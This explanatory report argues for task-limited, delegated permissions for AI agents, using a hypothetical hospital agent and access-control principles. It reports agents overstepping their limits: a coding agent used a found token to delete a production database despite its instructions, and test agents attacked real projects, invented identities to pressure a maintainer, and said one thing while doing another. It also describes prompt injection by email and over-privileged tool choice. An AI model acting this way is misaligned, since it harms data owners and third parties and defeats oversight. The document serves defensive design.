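# Bounded Delegated Authority for AI Agents: Why a Central Agent Should Not Hold Unlimited Standing Permissions

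## What it means for an agent to act on delegated authority

Bounded delegated authority is an approach to access control for AI agents, which are software systems in which a language model chooses actions and other programs carry them out. Under this approach, an agent has no authority of its own. It borrows authority for each task from a person, an office or a role, and it cannot borrow more than the lender holds. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes agents as systems that decide and act with limited human supervision in pursuit of complex goals. It puts open questions to the public, including how an organisation should handle agents that act "on behalf of" someone.

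The question of whose authority an agent is acting on matters most for a central agent, one that serves many people in an organisation and connects to many of its systems. The running example is an invented hospital whose central agent connects to mail, payroll, staff records and patient records. When a nurse asks for a leave balance, the agent acts for that nurse as an individual user. When the payroll office has it prepare the month's payments, the authority belongs to the office and stays there if a clerk resigns. When the on-call pharmacist asks for a patient's current prescriptions, the authority comes with the on-call role, which a different pharmacist will hold tomorrow.

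The easiest way to build such an agent is to give it a single login that opens all four systems and stays active. Delegated authority would change what happens when the agent acts.

### From request to act

A language model produces only text, so it needs other software to send a letter or change a salary. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes how that software acts for the model, which "never runs anything on its own". The developer gives the model a list of tools and the input format for each. When a tool fits the user's request, the model outputs a structured message with the tool's name and arguments. The developer's software reads the message, runs the operation and sends the result back to the model. The model then either requests another tool, which repeats the cycle, or gives a final answer.

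Suppose the nurse asks how much leave remains this year. The model outputs a request to look up employee 2291's leave balance. The software sends the request to the staff-records system with a credential, which is a password, key or token the system uses to determine what the sender may do. The system accepts the credential and returns 46 hours, and the model states the figure in a sentence.

The credential is used at the middle step, and the model never needs to see it. It often belongs to a service account, which is a login for a program rather than a person. Hospitals had service accounts long before they had AI. The nightly backup program has one, for example, but it does one job for one owner. When a central agent works through a service account, the staff-records system receives the same login whether the agent is acting for the nurse, for the payroll office or without a request from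 anyone.

At that middle step, ordinary software can also compare the model's request with a rule and block it before anything happens. An enforcement point is a component outside the model that does this for each act. It can be in a gateway in front of the tools, in the program that works through a queue, or in the target system itself, as Shajari (2026) points out in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, but it must guard the place where the effect occurs. For web search, code execution and a few other tools, Anthropic's own servers run the operation and usually finish before the developer's software receives anything, so a check in that software would come too late.

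### Ability, permission and authority

In late April 2026, a coding agent deleted a live production database hosted on Railway, a cloud hosting company. According to the company's account, given by Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent was working on a customer's machine when it found a Railway access token stored on disk. It used the token to send a one-line command that deleted the storage volume holding the database. Railway's API accepted the token and ran the command, as it would have for a deployment script. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database. On Abdelwahab's reading, deletion had come up as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. Railway later recovered the data.

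The agent could read files on the machine and send requests over the internet, so it could use any key it found there. The token permitted more than the work required. Railway offers tokens limited to a single project or workspace, but this one covered everything in the customer's account. The agent had authority only to do the task a person had given it, which did not include deleting the production database. The deletion was therefore within the agent's ability and the token's permissions but outside the agent's authority, and Railway's software checked only the token.

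Railway has an interest in emphasising the customer's choice of token, though Abdelwahab concedes that the company's process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path led to one that was too broad. On 1 May, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the company's remedy, which was to make deletions through the programming interface reversible for 48 hours, as they already were on its website. This makes the same mistake much less damaging but does not distinguish authorised deletions from unauthorised ones. A narrower token would have helped a little more, because a token for another project could not have deleted the production volume, whatever the model proposed. But even a token limited to the task's project would not have prevented the deletion if that project had contained the production volume and the task had required only a restart.

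Writers on the subject distinguish ability from authority in much the same way, but use different terms. *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a Decentralized Identity Foundation draft by Bucci and Lu, defines functionality as what a system is able to do and authority as "the legitimate right to act". A system can work accurately while exceeding its authority, or do damage while staying within it if the limits are badly set. *ARC* (2026), a governance proposal for robots, has an example that would fit the hospital: a machine that is able to administer medication does not automatically have permission to do so on a ward. *ARC* calls this ability "capability", a term best avoided here because in computer security it can also mean an unforgeable token that proves its holder's right of access, which is nearly the opposite.

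The gap between permission and authority is harder to see, because credentials are meant to express authority. Bucci and Lu explain that they do so imperfectly, since a credential can permit a program to perform a class of actions without recording the purposes and conditions of the original grant. For example, the hospital's payroll office may want the agent to look up one home address so that it can post one tax form, but the credential that makes this possible will probably read "staff records: view".

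The same gap exists for human employees. A nurse's login may give access to the chart of a neighbour on another ward, and the hospital relies on the nurse not to look. According to Shajari, professional duty, supervision, and the prospect of losing one's job or reputation make that reliance tolerable. Some of these safeguards translate into software (separation of duties, for instance, can become a second person's approval), but an agent has no career to lose. Bucci and Lu go further, arguing that automated systems do not replicate the judgement of a human delegate who asks for clarification or declines to act. That claim is too sweeping for current language models, since Anthropic's own guide lists refusal among the ways a tool cycle can end. Still, the Railway case suggests that a model's restraint is inadequate as the only barrier between a broad credential and a live database.

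### Who lends, and on what terms

The party that delegates authority is called a principal. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder that the field still builds on, defines a principal in its glossary as the entity that receives authorisations in a computer system, and hence as "the unit of accountability". In a hospital, a principal is a person, office or system that can hold authority and be recorded as the source of an act. The nurse, the payroll office and the role of on-call pharmacist are all principals.

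*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent work, counts agents among the principals. Without an identity of its own, an agent's acts could not be told apart from those of the person behind it. Identity is separate from authority, however, and *Overlaying Governance* (2026) requires each action to be checked against both the agent's own identity and the authority it has inherited through delegation. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which is about agents that operate a customer's account on an online platform, calls an agent's authority "derivative". The customer could operate the account by hand but lets the agent do it, and the agent gains no right of access of its own.

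When an agent serves one customer with one account, it is clear whose authority it is using. This is less clear for the hospital's agent, which may act for several hundred people in a day. Some of them may have authority over one another's records, and the same person may make a request as an individual employee on Monday and on behalf of the payroll office on Tuesday.

A lender can give an agent two kinds of permission. A standing permission stays in force between tasks. The login that opens all four hospital systems is a bundle of standing permissions. A task grant is a permission for one task, with stated limits and an end. Zhou and Zhang describe it as part of the user's authority, handed over under conditions and within the organisation's policy. They use "approval" only for an explicit confirmation from a user or reviewer that allows one sensitive operation or widens the grant.

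*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists what a grant should specify: the resource, the operation, bounds on values, an expiry time, whether the agent may pass the permission on, and any approval required. For the nurse's question about leave, the agent would receive a grant to read the leave balance of employee 2291 until six o'clock this evening, with no right to pass it on and no approval needed. The standing alternative would be "staff records: view, all employees". The agent could find the answer of 46 hours with either permission, but the standing one would also have let it view any employee's staff records that afternoon.

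### Two principles from 1975

Both the worry and the remedy predate AI agents. Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protecting information on shared computers, two of which are most relevant here.

"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" defines least privilege as the principle that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The paper's main reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or an error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse of a privilege, because fewer programs have held it. Both reasons apply to the hospital's agent.

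Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to the programs of 1975. One could read those programs to see what permissions they needed, but an agent chooses its steps as it works, and its choices affect which permissions it needs. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an assistant that prepares a report from approved records. It can process the records locally or send them to an outside service, which requires permission to disclose the contents as well as read them. The user asked only for a report. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can establish least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions are not fully predictable when it goes into service, but they do not answer. Task grants are at best a partial answer. They move the decision from installation to the time of the task, when the hospital knows far more about what the agent needs, though still not everything.

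The other principle is complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Saltzer and Schroeder drew two requirements from it that apply to agents. First, the system must reliably identify the source of every request. A shared service account fails this requirement because every request appears to come from the same source. Second, designers should be suspicious of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed since then.

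Shajari describes how an automated trading system can act on authority it no longer has. An order passes its check and joins a queue, but new evidence leads the control system to lower the agent's trading limit before a program submits the order to the broker. If the program treats everything in the queue as approved, it submits an order that is no longer authorised. Shajari's design gives each authorisation a version number and checks that number again before submission. In tests with a simulated broker, a gateway rejected the outdated orders. More generally, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a fresh check at every privileged action, especially after delays, retries and handovers between agents.

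The sources disagree about how much counts as an access. Bucci and Lu hold that a system exercises authority only when an operation commits resources or changes something, not when it analyses or recommends. That threshold is too high for a hospital. An agent that opens a patient's psychiatric notes to write a better summary has changed nothing, but it may already have caused harm. Shajari's safer rule is that reading needs at least as much scrutiny as writing when it can disclose something. Zhou and Zhang also note that permission to read a document does not include permission to send it. The pharmacist's authority to see a prescription list, for example, does not cover mailing it to an outside address.

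### Four questions for every act

Complete mediation requires a check on every act, and leaves open what the check should examine. At Railway it examined whether the token was valid and whether it covered the volume. For the hospital's agent the enforcement point needs the answers to four questions, each time:

- The initiator: whose request or standing instruction started this act, and was that principal acting as a private user, for an office or in a role?
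- The target: which particular object, account, system or recipient will the act affect?
- The exact action: which operation will the software carry out, and with what amount, recipient, content or other parameters?
- The subject's sensitivity: how much harm could come to the person or matter that the act concerns?

All four questions are easy to answer when the nurse asks about leave, but they would not all be easy if one detail changed. The nurse might ask for a colleague's balance, or ask the agent to change the balance instead of reading it, or the employee might be someone whose absence is itself confidential medical information. A credential that reads "staff records: view" would block the change but allow the other two requests.

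## What goes wrong when a central agent holds every permission

A credential that reads "staff records: view" would at least stop the hospital's agent from changing a leave balance. A single login with full access to mail, payroll, staff records and patient records would stop nothing. The case against giving a central agent such a login rests on four premises:

- The agent will sometimes make a mistake, or someone will manipulate it.
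- The agent's permissions limit the damage it can do when that happens.
- Most of the agent's work needs only a small part of those permissions.
- An act is legitimate only if someone entitled to ask for it has asked.

The premises about mistakes, damage and need form an argument about risk. If mistakes are inevitable and the agent's permissions determine how bad the worst one can be, the hospital should remove every permission the work does not require. The premise about legitimacy would hold even if the agent never made a mistake. The evidence is strongest on mistakes and manipulation, and thin on how little access ordinary work requires.

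### How a compiler destroyed the billing records

The standard example of manipulation is an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, and it involved no AI. Hardy described it in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988, about eleven years after it happened, and calls the story "nearly true", with inessential details changed.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The compiler was stored in a directory called SYSX. A customer could name a file, and the compiler would write debugging output to it. To learn which features of the programming language people used, Tymshare's engineers also had the compiler record statistics in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. They therefore gave the compiler a permission its customers did not have, which let it write to any file in SYSX.

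The company's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called BILL. A customer who had learned that name entered it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system to open the file for writing. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write in SYSX and opened the file. The compiler then overwrote the billing records with debugging output, and Tymshare lost them.

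Hardy considered and rejected the obvious repairs. The compiler could write only in the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write a customer's output in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to SYSX. It could refuse to write to BILL by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

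Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler running with "authority stemming from two sources". Some came from the customer who ran it, and some was its own, for the statistics. When it asked to open a file, it could not indicate which authority it was using. A program in this position is a confused deputy, because a less privileged party can get it to use its own authority on that party's behalf.

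As a patch, Tymshare added a command that let a program switch between its two authorities. Under the customer's authority, the request to open BILL would have failed, as it should. But some of the company's programs soon needed more than two authorities, and there were other kinds of permission besides file access. Meanwhile, the rules for opening a file had grown to contain fourteen "and"s and "or"s. The hospital's agent may borrow authority from several hundred people in a day, so a switch between two authorities would not be enough.

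### Doors without keys

The compiler opened BILL without specifying which permission it was using. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) call this ambient authority, which is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". (They use "authority" to mean the ability to reach a resource, which is closer to what other writing on this subject calls a permission.) They compare it to a world without keys, where doors open automatically for anyone allowed through. File permissions in Unix, a family of operating systems, work this way. A program names a file, and the request succeeds or fails without the program presenting a particular permission.

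Least privilege would have helped at Tymshare, where the compiler needed access only to STAT. But Miller and colleagues retell the story with a compiler that also needs to write to BILL to record charges. The customer's trick still works in that version, because the compiler has only the access it needs but uses it for the wrong purpose.

They favour Hardy's remedy, which is to make the name of a thing inseparable from the permission to use it. The customer would hand over an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and allows writing to it. A customer with no right to BILL would have no token for it, and the compiler would use its own token only for its own records. Keys that are separate from names are less reliable, because a program that tries every key it has until one works can be confused in the same way.

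A central agent with one login is in the same position as the compiler. Suppose a nurse asks the hospital's agent for a colleague's home address, which the nurse's own login would not show. The model outputs a request for the address, and the software sends it under the agent's service account. The staff-records system checks that account, finds that it may view every employee's record, and returns the address. Nothing checks what the nurse may see. A credential that named both the nurse and the agent would have let the system check both sets of permissions. The nurse need not have intended any harm, and could reasonably have assumed that the agent would only share what a nurse was allowed to know.

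Someone with no account at the hospital can do the same thing through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that an AI system will read. For example, an outsider emails the payroll office a line telling any AI assistant to forward the staff list to an outside address. The agent reads the email while sorting the office's mail, and its login gives it access to both the mail and the list. Tymshare's compiler received the file name in a slot meant for file names, and a customer could at worst misdirect some output. A language model receives the office's request and the outsider's email as one stream of text. If it treats the line in the email as a request, the outsider can ask for anything the login allows.

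### Mistakes without an attacker

An AI agent deleted a database that PocketOS hosted on Railway, and nobody had tricked the agent into doing it. PocketOS makes software that runs reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental companies. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. Most of the details beyond Railway's own account come only from PocketOS's founder.

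Crane wrote the next day, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, that the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By Crane's account, the agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete production storage. The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, the rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars.

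Crane and Railway disagree about whether a narrower token existed. Crane wrote that every Railway token was in effect all-powerful, while Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, lists narrower ones. Both may have a point, because Abdelwahab's list, apart from a login scheme for third-party apps, sorts tokens by how much of the account they cover and includes none for domain changes alone. Crane at first believed the incident had deleted the recent backups too, and restored a three-month-old copy. Abdelwahab says the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate copies off site. In a 27 April post quoted by Tom's Hardware, Crane confirmed that Railway had recovered the data.

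The "confession" in Crane's title is the agent's answer when asked why it had done this. The agent listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. The answer deserves less weight than the title gives it, because a model generates its explanation of an earlier act afterward, and that explanation may not describe what led to the act. It is more useful to know that, according to Crane, the agent's instructions already prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested, and the deletion went ahead anyway.

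Three months later, a worse incident occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such acts, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 acted this way in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

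AISI had deliberately left the internet open and switched off the developers' misuse filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within its intended scope. Because of these unusual conditions, the incident cannot be used to estimate how often a hospital's agent would misbehave. Anthropic has reported four further incidents, all in tests where a misconfiguration had connected its models to the open internet. It then had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as severe. Such behaviour seems rare, but a central agent working around the clock would have many chances to misbehave.

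Both incidents involved agents that could apparently state the limit they were crossing. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated copies of the AISI exercise. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. An organisation that tests its agent by asking what it would do could therefore get the right answers from an agent that acts differently. In a follow-up on the incident, AISI (2026) concluded that test environments have to prevent harm by models "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

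### Which tools agents choose

Incidents are a poor guide to agents' everyday behaviour, but three sets of tests from 2026 measure how often an agent picks a more powerful tool than its task requires.

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, built ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks in eight fields, including healthcare and government. Each task comes with six tools, any of which can complete it. Three have ordinary permissions and three have more than the task needs. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, print one task in full, in which someone asks the agent to change an employee's manager. The ordinary tools make the change through the normal process, with its checks and notifications. One of the more powerful tools writes directly to the employee database,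 and another uses master credentials to change every corporate directory at once.

To make the tasks more realistic, Yang and colleagues had the ordinary tools return temporary errors, such as a lost connection, and gave the agent five turns. They counted a task as over-privileged if the agent used a more powerful tool before trying every ordinary one. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of tasks. The rates ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download.

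Tool errors made the models much more likely to use powerful tools. GPT-5.2 used a powerful tool first in only five of the 544 tasks, but it switched to one after trying a single ordinary tool in 13 tasks and after trying two in 35. Parkinson and colleagues later ran some of the smaller models with and without errors. When every tool worked the first time, Qwen3-8B used a powerful one in 8.1% of tasks. With errors, it used one too early in 56.6%. Hospital systems time out every day, so the figure with errors is probably the one to plan for.

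Ordinary safety training did not stop agents from making over-privileged choices. Yang and colleagues trained two small models with a published method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. One model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, and the other's from 41.9% to 6.7%. But the first model's rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%, and the second's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Learning to refuse harmful requests does not teach a model which tool to use for a harmless one, such as changing an employee's manager. Training aimed directly at over-privileged choices worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%.

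In October 2026 Parkinson and colleagues tried a simpler remedy. They added a short label to each tool's description, giving its class (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. They then ran all 544 tasks on eight models, seven of which had been in the original test. The table gives percentages of tasks. "Too early" is the measure Yang and colleagues used, and "at any point" also counts powerful tools that the agent called after trying all three ordinary ones.

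| Model | Too early, Yang and colleagues | Too early, Parkinson and colleagues, no labels | Too early, with labels | At any point, no labels | At any point, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9 | 56.6 | 40.6 | 70.4 | 66.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9 | 12.9 | 3.9 | 12.9 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3 | 38.4 | 19.1 | 77.2 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8 | 18.6 | 5.7 | 62.9 | 71.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0 | 18.0 | 5.5 | 87.3 | 76.5 |
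| GPT-5.2 | 9.7 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 16.0 | 9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 7.9 | 5.9 |

The labels cut early use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, on Qwen3.5-397B. A control label in the same format, but about response times, produced no reduction on any model, so the content of the label mattered. The results in the last two columns are less encouraging. With labels, most of the models still escalated after trying each ordinary tool once, although every ordinary tool in these tests works on the second attempt and no agent needed a powerful one. On Qwen3.5-397B, labels raised the share of tasks completed without any powerful tool only from 18.8% to 21.5%. Adding an instruction to prefer minimal permissions and to retry at the same level raised it to 51.1%.

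Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.9% in one study and 12.9% in the other on the same tasks, which suggests that such rates depend heavily on how the model is run. Part of its improvement also came from failing to finish tasks, often while calling tools that did not exist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best record on privilege but completed only a fifth of the tasks without labels. It typically tried each ordinary tool once, reported the errors and stopped. That is probably the right way to fail in a payroll system, even though it leaves the work unfinished.

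The other test, *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), has a stricter design and higher failure rates. It examines how ten models use skills, which are written guides that tell an agent how to do one kind of job and where the job's limits lie. The models first had to choose the least privileged skill that could handle a request about email, online shopping or files. They failed to do so in 35.5% to 52.7% of cases. Then they received a skill's full text, including its limits, along with every tool in that domain, and had to list the tools they would use. They failed in 45.2% to 66.6% of cases. When a broader tool was more convenient because it needed fewer details from the agent, they failed in 75.0% to 97.8% of cases.

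Those fail rates overstate the problem somewhat, because they include empty or unreadable answers as well as excessive ones, and because the tool test counts any tool outside the minimum set as excess, even if it is no more powerful than the others. Counting unusable answers affects one of the paper's main conclusions, that larger models are no safer. GPT-5.4 failed more often at tool choice than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, at 66.6% against 59.3%. But 22.8 points of GPT-5.4's failures were cases with no usable answer, and it overreached less often than the smaller model, in 43.8% of cases against 58.8%. The results are still bad, though. Even the best model listed tools outside the minimum set in 45% of cases, after reading where the limits were.

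None of the three tests covers the leading models of late 2026, which may well do better, as the stronger models in ToolPrivBench generally did. FORTIS tests models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, while Parkinson and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, using the newer Sonnet 5.5 to draft the labels. All three tests are also simulations in which a powerful tool was always available. An organisation can control that condition, because an agent cannot pick a tool with master credentials if nobody has connected it. Both Li and colleagues and Parkinson and colleagues conclude that enforcement has to happen outside the model.

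### How much damage, and how much access the work needs

Suppose the hospital has 3,000 staff records, and the agent's standing login permits 40 operations on each, such as viewing an address, changing a bank account or ending a contract. The agent can then perform any of 40 × 3,000 = 120,000 acts at any time. If a nurse moves house and asks the agent to update the address, a task grant would permit only two acts, reading the old address and writing the new one, and would expire after ten minutes.

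For a fairer comparison with a whole year of standing access, suppose the hospital issues 500 such grants a day. Together they last 5,000 minutes, and a day has 1,440, so on average about three and a half grants are open at any moment. Those grants allow about seven possible acts, compared with 120,000 under the standing login.

These numbers are invented, and a count of acts is not a measure of harm. Looking up 3,000 job titles does less damage than changing one bank account to a thief's. But the direction of the comparison does not depend on the numbers. Let P be the set of acts that the agent's permissions allow, and let h(a) be the harm done by an act a, however one chooses to measure it. The worst single act has harm

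max h(a), taken over all a in P.

If the hospital replaces P with a smaller subset of P, this maximum cannot rise. The harm from not acting can rise, for instance when the pharmacist needs a record that no grant covers, and this is the main drawback of narrow permissions. The maximum describes only one act at a time, and several acts that are harmless individually can together cause harm.

The PocketOS deletion fits this picture, since the token allowed the worst act available and the agent happened to perform it. The AISI incident fits less neatly because the agent had no special access to the software project it attacked. Its open internet connection was enough for it to create accounts and submit code. So P has to include everything the agent can reach, and an organisation that counts only logins will get P wrong.

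Better counting does not close a second gap. An agent that can write to people can try to persuade them to use their own authority, so the possible damage extends to whatever those people can do. The invented identities were meant to persuade a maintainer to accept the code in this way. The hospital's agent needs to send mail to be useful. If it wrote to the payroll office asking for an urgent change to a bank account, only the office's caution could prevent the change, much as only the maintainer's caution could keep the code out.

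Permissions determine only the maximum damage an agent can do. An organisation that cannot narrow a permission can sometimes make the actions it allows reversible, as Railway did with deletions.

The premise that most work needs little access has the weakest evidence. PocketOS is one clear case in its favour, since managing domains did not require permission to delete storage, and the staging task did not require access to production. ToolPrivBench cannot settle the question because its tasks are designed so that the ordinary tools always suffice. Better evidence would compare the permissions that working agents hold in real organisations with the ones they use.

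Without such a record, the argument has to rest on the kind of work the agent does. Most requests to a hospital's agent concern one person and one or two facts, but some tasks need much wider access. The monthly payroll run has to touch all 3,000 records, though it might need only three operations on each, 9,000 in total, over a few hours. An investigation into a suspected break-in may need very wide access at very short notice.

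Broad logins are common because nobody knows days ahead what an agent will have to do, and people who defend them can also make this point in reply. Over a year the agent may well need most of the 120,000 acts, but at any given moment it needs only a handful, and the premise is plausible only as a claim about a given moment. A task grant can cover just that handful, instead of the whole year's needs as a standing login must, provided that someone or something can work out quickly enough which acts are needed.

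### Would a trustworthy agent need limits?

Suppose the models improve so much that the hospital's agent never misreads a request, never picks a tool more powerful than the task requires, and recognises every hidden instruction in its email. It might then seem safe to give the agent the login to every system.

Tymshare's compiler is a useful test because, as Hardy wrote, "When the code was written to produce the output it was correct!" The code put the customer's output in the file the customer named. It became wrong later, when the engineers added a permission, even though no one changed that code.

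An intelligent agent might have noticed that BILL was an odd place for debugging output, but it could not have told from the file name whether this customer was allowed to write there. Hardy pointed out that someone with legitimate access to SYSX might have a good reason to send output there, and whether this customer had that access depended on what Tymshare had decided. Even a faultless agent would have to find out who was asking and look up what that person was allowed to do. That is the permission check itself, so the only remaining disagreement would be about where the check should run.

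An agent that holds every permission can cause problems even when its changes are correct. For example, it might notice that a nurse is on the wrong pay grade and correct the salary to match the contract. But the payroll office is responsible for deciding on pay changes, and it hasn't decided on this one. It may be holding the change back until it has settled the back pay, or it may want to know why its totals have moved. The office can't answer for the payroll if changes appear in it that nobody there requested, even correct ones.

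A standing instruction from the office responsible counts as a request, so nobody has to ask for each night's backup separately. Emergencies are harder. If the agent sees someone emptying the payroll account at three in the morning, it seems absurd for it to wait until the office opens. The hospital can deal with this by deciding in advance under what conditions the agent may freeze payments on behalf of the finance office. If it has made no such decision and the agent freezes the payments anyway, people will probably forgive the agent's makers, as they forgive a passer-by who breaks a window to get someone out of a fire, but the agent still has no standing permission to freeze payments.

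The premise about legitimacy, however, requires only that someone entitled has asked for each act, not that the agent's permissions be narrow. A faultless agent could hold the login to everything, use it only when the right person asked, and act legitimately every time. The case for narrow permissions therefore has to rest on the argument about risk.

Some risk would remain even then. The hospital would have no sure way to tell a faultless agent from one that had not failed yet, and the experiments with Mythos 5 suggest that asking the agent would not help much. The login is also separate from the agent, so a thief who copied even a perfectly trustworthy agent's login could perform any of the 120,000 acts without being restrained by the agent's good judgement.

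## The initiator: on whose authority the agent acts

When a nurse asks the hospital's agent for a colleague's home address, the staff-records system can refuse only if it can tell that a nurse is asking and what that nurse may see. The check on the initiator supplies both facts, and it caps the agent at what the initiator could have done in the same capacity. The hospital also sets a ceiling on what the agent may do for anyone, and a task grant covers only the job in hand. An act has to fall within all of these limits:

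effective authority = initiator's authority in that capacity ∩ agent's own ceiling ∩ task grant

The intersection (∩) contains only the acts in all three sets. Suppose a clerk, acting for the payroll office, asks the agent to prepare October's payments, but the grant for this job is too broad.

| Act | Payroll office may do it | Agent's ceiling allows it | Task grant covers it | Agent may do it |
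|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read October's hours and pay rates | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Draft the payments | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Change a pay rate | yes | yes | no | no |
| Release money to the bank | yes | no | yes | no |
| Read disciplinary files | no | yes | yes | no |

The grant stops the agent from changing a pay rate, which the job does not need. The careless grant does cover releasing money and reading the disciplinary files, but the ceiling blocks the first and the office's own limits block the second. Without the initiator's limits, the agent could use its own authority to do things the initiator may not, as Tymshare's compiler did. Without the ceiling, it could do anything the finance director may do, whether the request came from the director or from someone who had stolen the director's session. The grant also keeps an agent that is answering a nurse's question about leave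 from reaching everything the nurse can.

### Establishing who asked

The rule fails if the software misidentifies the initiator. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) describes such a flaw in the AI platform of ServiceNow, which makes workflow software for large organisations. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found it in 2025. To link a chat to a person's account, the platform relied on a secret written into its code plus an email address. An attacker who knew only a person's email address could pose as that person, even an administrator, and direct agents with their privileges. Permission checks could not prevent this, because they compared each action with the rights of the impersonated person, who had not made the request.

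*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) starts from the fact that people never address a computer directly. Requests arrive on a channel, such as a terminal, a network connection or an encrypted link, and the system has to work out from the channel which principal is responsible. The hospital's system therefore identifies the initiator from the nurse's login session, not from a typed sentence such as "I am the payroll manager".

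An agent built on a language model can easily mistake whose authority it is acting on. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants built around one person. It points out that standard chat formats put all human input into a single "user" role, and that an assistant may take a bystander's words for its user's. The software around the model therefore has to attach the initiator's identity to the task and store it where the model cannot change it.

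### Acting as the user, or for the user

Once the software has identified the nurse as the requester, it has to pass this information to the staff-records system. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes two ways of doing so. Under impersonation, the agent presents a credential that identifies only the nurse, so the receiving system cannot tell the agent from the nurse. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the credential names both the nurse and the agent.

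The standard allows an impersonating token to have a narrow scope and a short life, or even to work only once. Even with these limits, the staff-records system cannot apply the agent's permission ceiling if it cannot detect the agent, and its log will attribute the agent's actions to the nurse.

Sometimes the receiving system also needs information about what the agent cannot do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with a doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal treats it as a doctor and gives it everything, including a specialist's video assessment, but the agent can process only text. It produces a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. The doctor may then choose the wrong treatment. If the portal had been able to identify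 the user as a text-only agent, it could have requested that a person review the video.

RFC 8693 builds on OAuth, a widely used protocol through which a person can let one program use an account held with another without handing over a password. In a token exchange, a program sends one or more tokens to an authorization server, the service that issues tokens, and gets back a new one suited to the job. When the nurse asks about leave, it would go like this:

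1. The agent's software sends the nurse's token, which the standard requires. This token identifies the party on whose behalf the agent is asking.
2. It also sends the agent's own token, which is optional, together with the name of the target system and the scope it wants, here "read leave balance".
3. The server validates both tokens. The nurse's token may contain a field called "may_act", which identifies a party allowed to act for the nurse, and the server can use it to decide whether this agent qualifies.
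4. The server returns a new token for the staff-records system. Its main identity is the nurse's, and a field called "act" identifies the agent as the current actor. The server should also state how long the token will last, and must state the scope if it differs from the one requested.

The standard calls the nurse the token's "subject", the party the agent acts for, no matter whose records the agent opens. If a task passes through several agents, the "act" field can also record the earlier actors.

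This lets the hospital record who is acting for whom, but places few limits on what they do. If the agent doesn't send its own token, the result can only be impersonation. Even if it sends its own token along with that of the party it acts for, the server's configuration determines whether the new token names both parties. The "may_act" field identifies who may act, but not what they may do or until when. The standard suggests a restricted scope and a short lifetime to protect against abuse, but requires neither.

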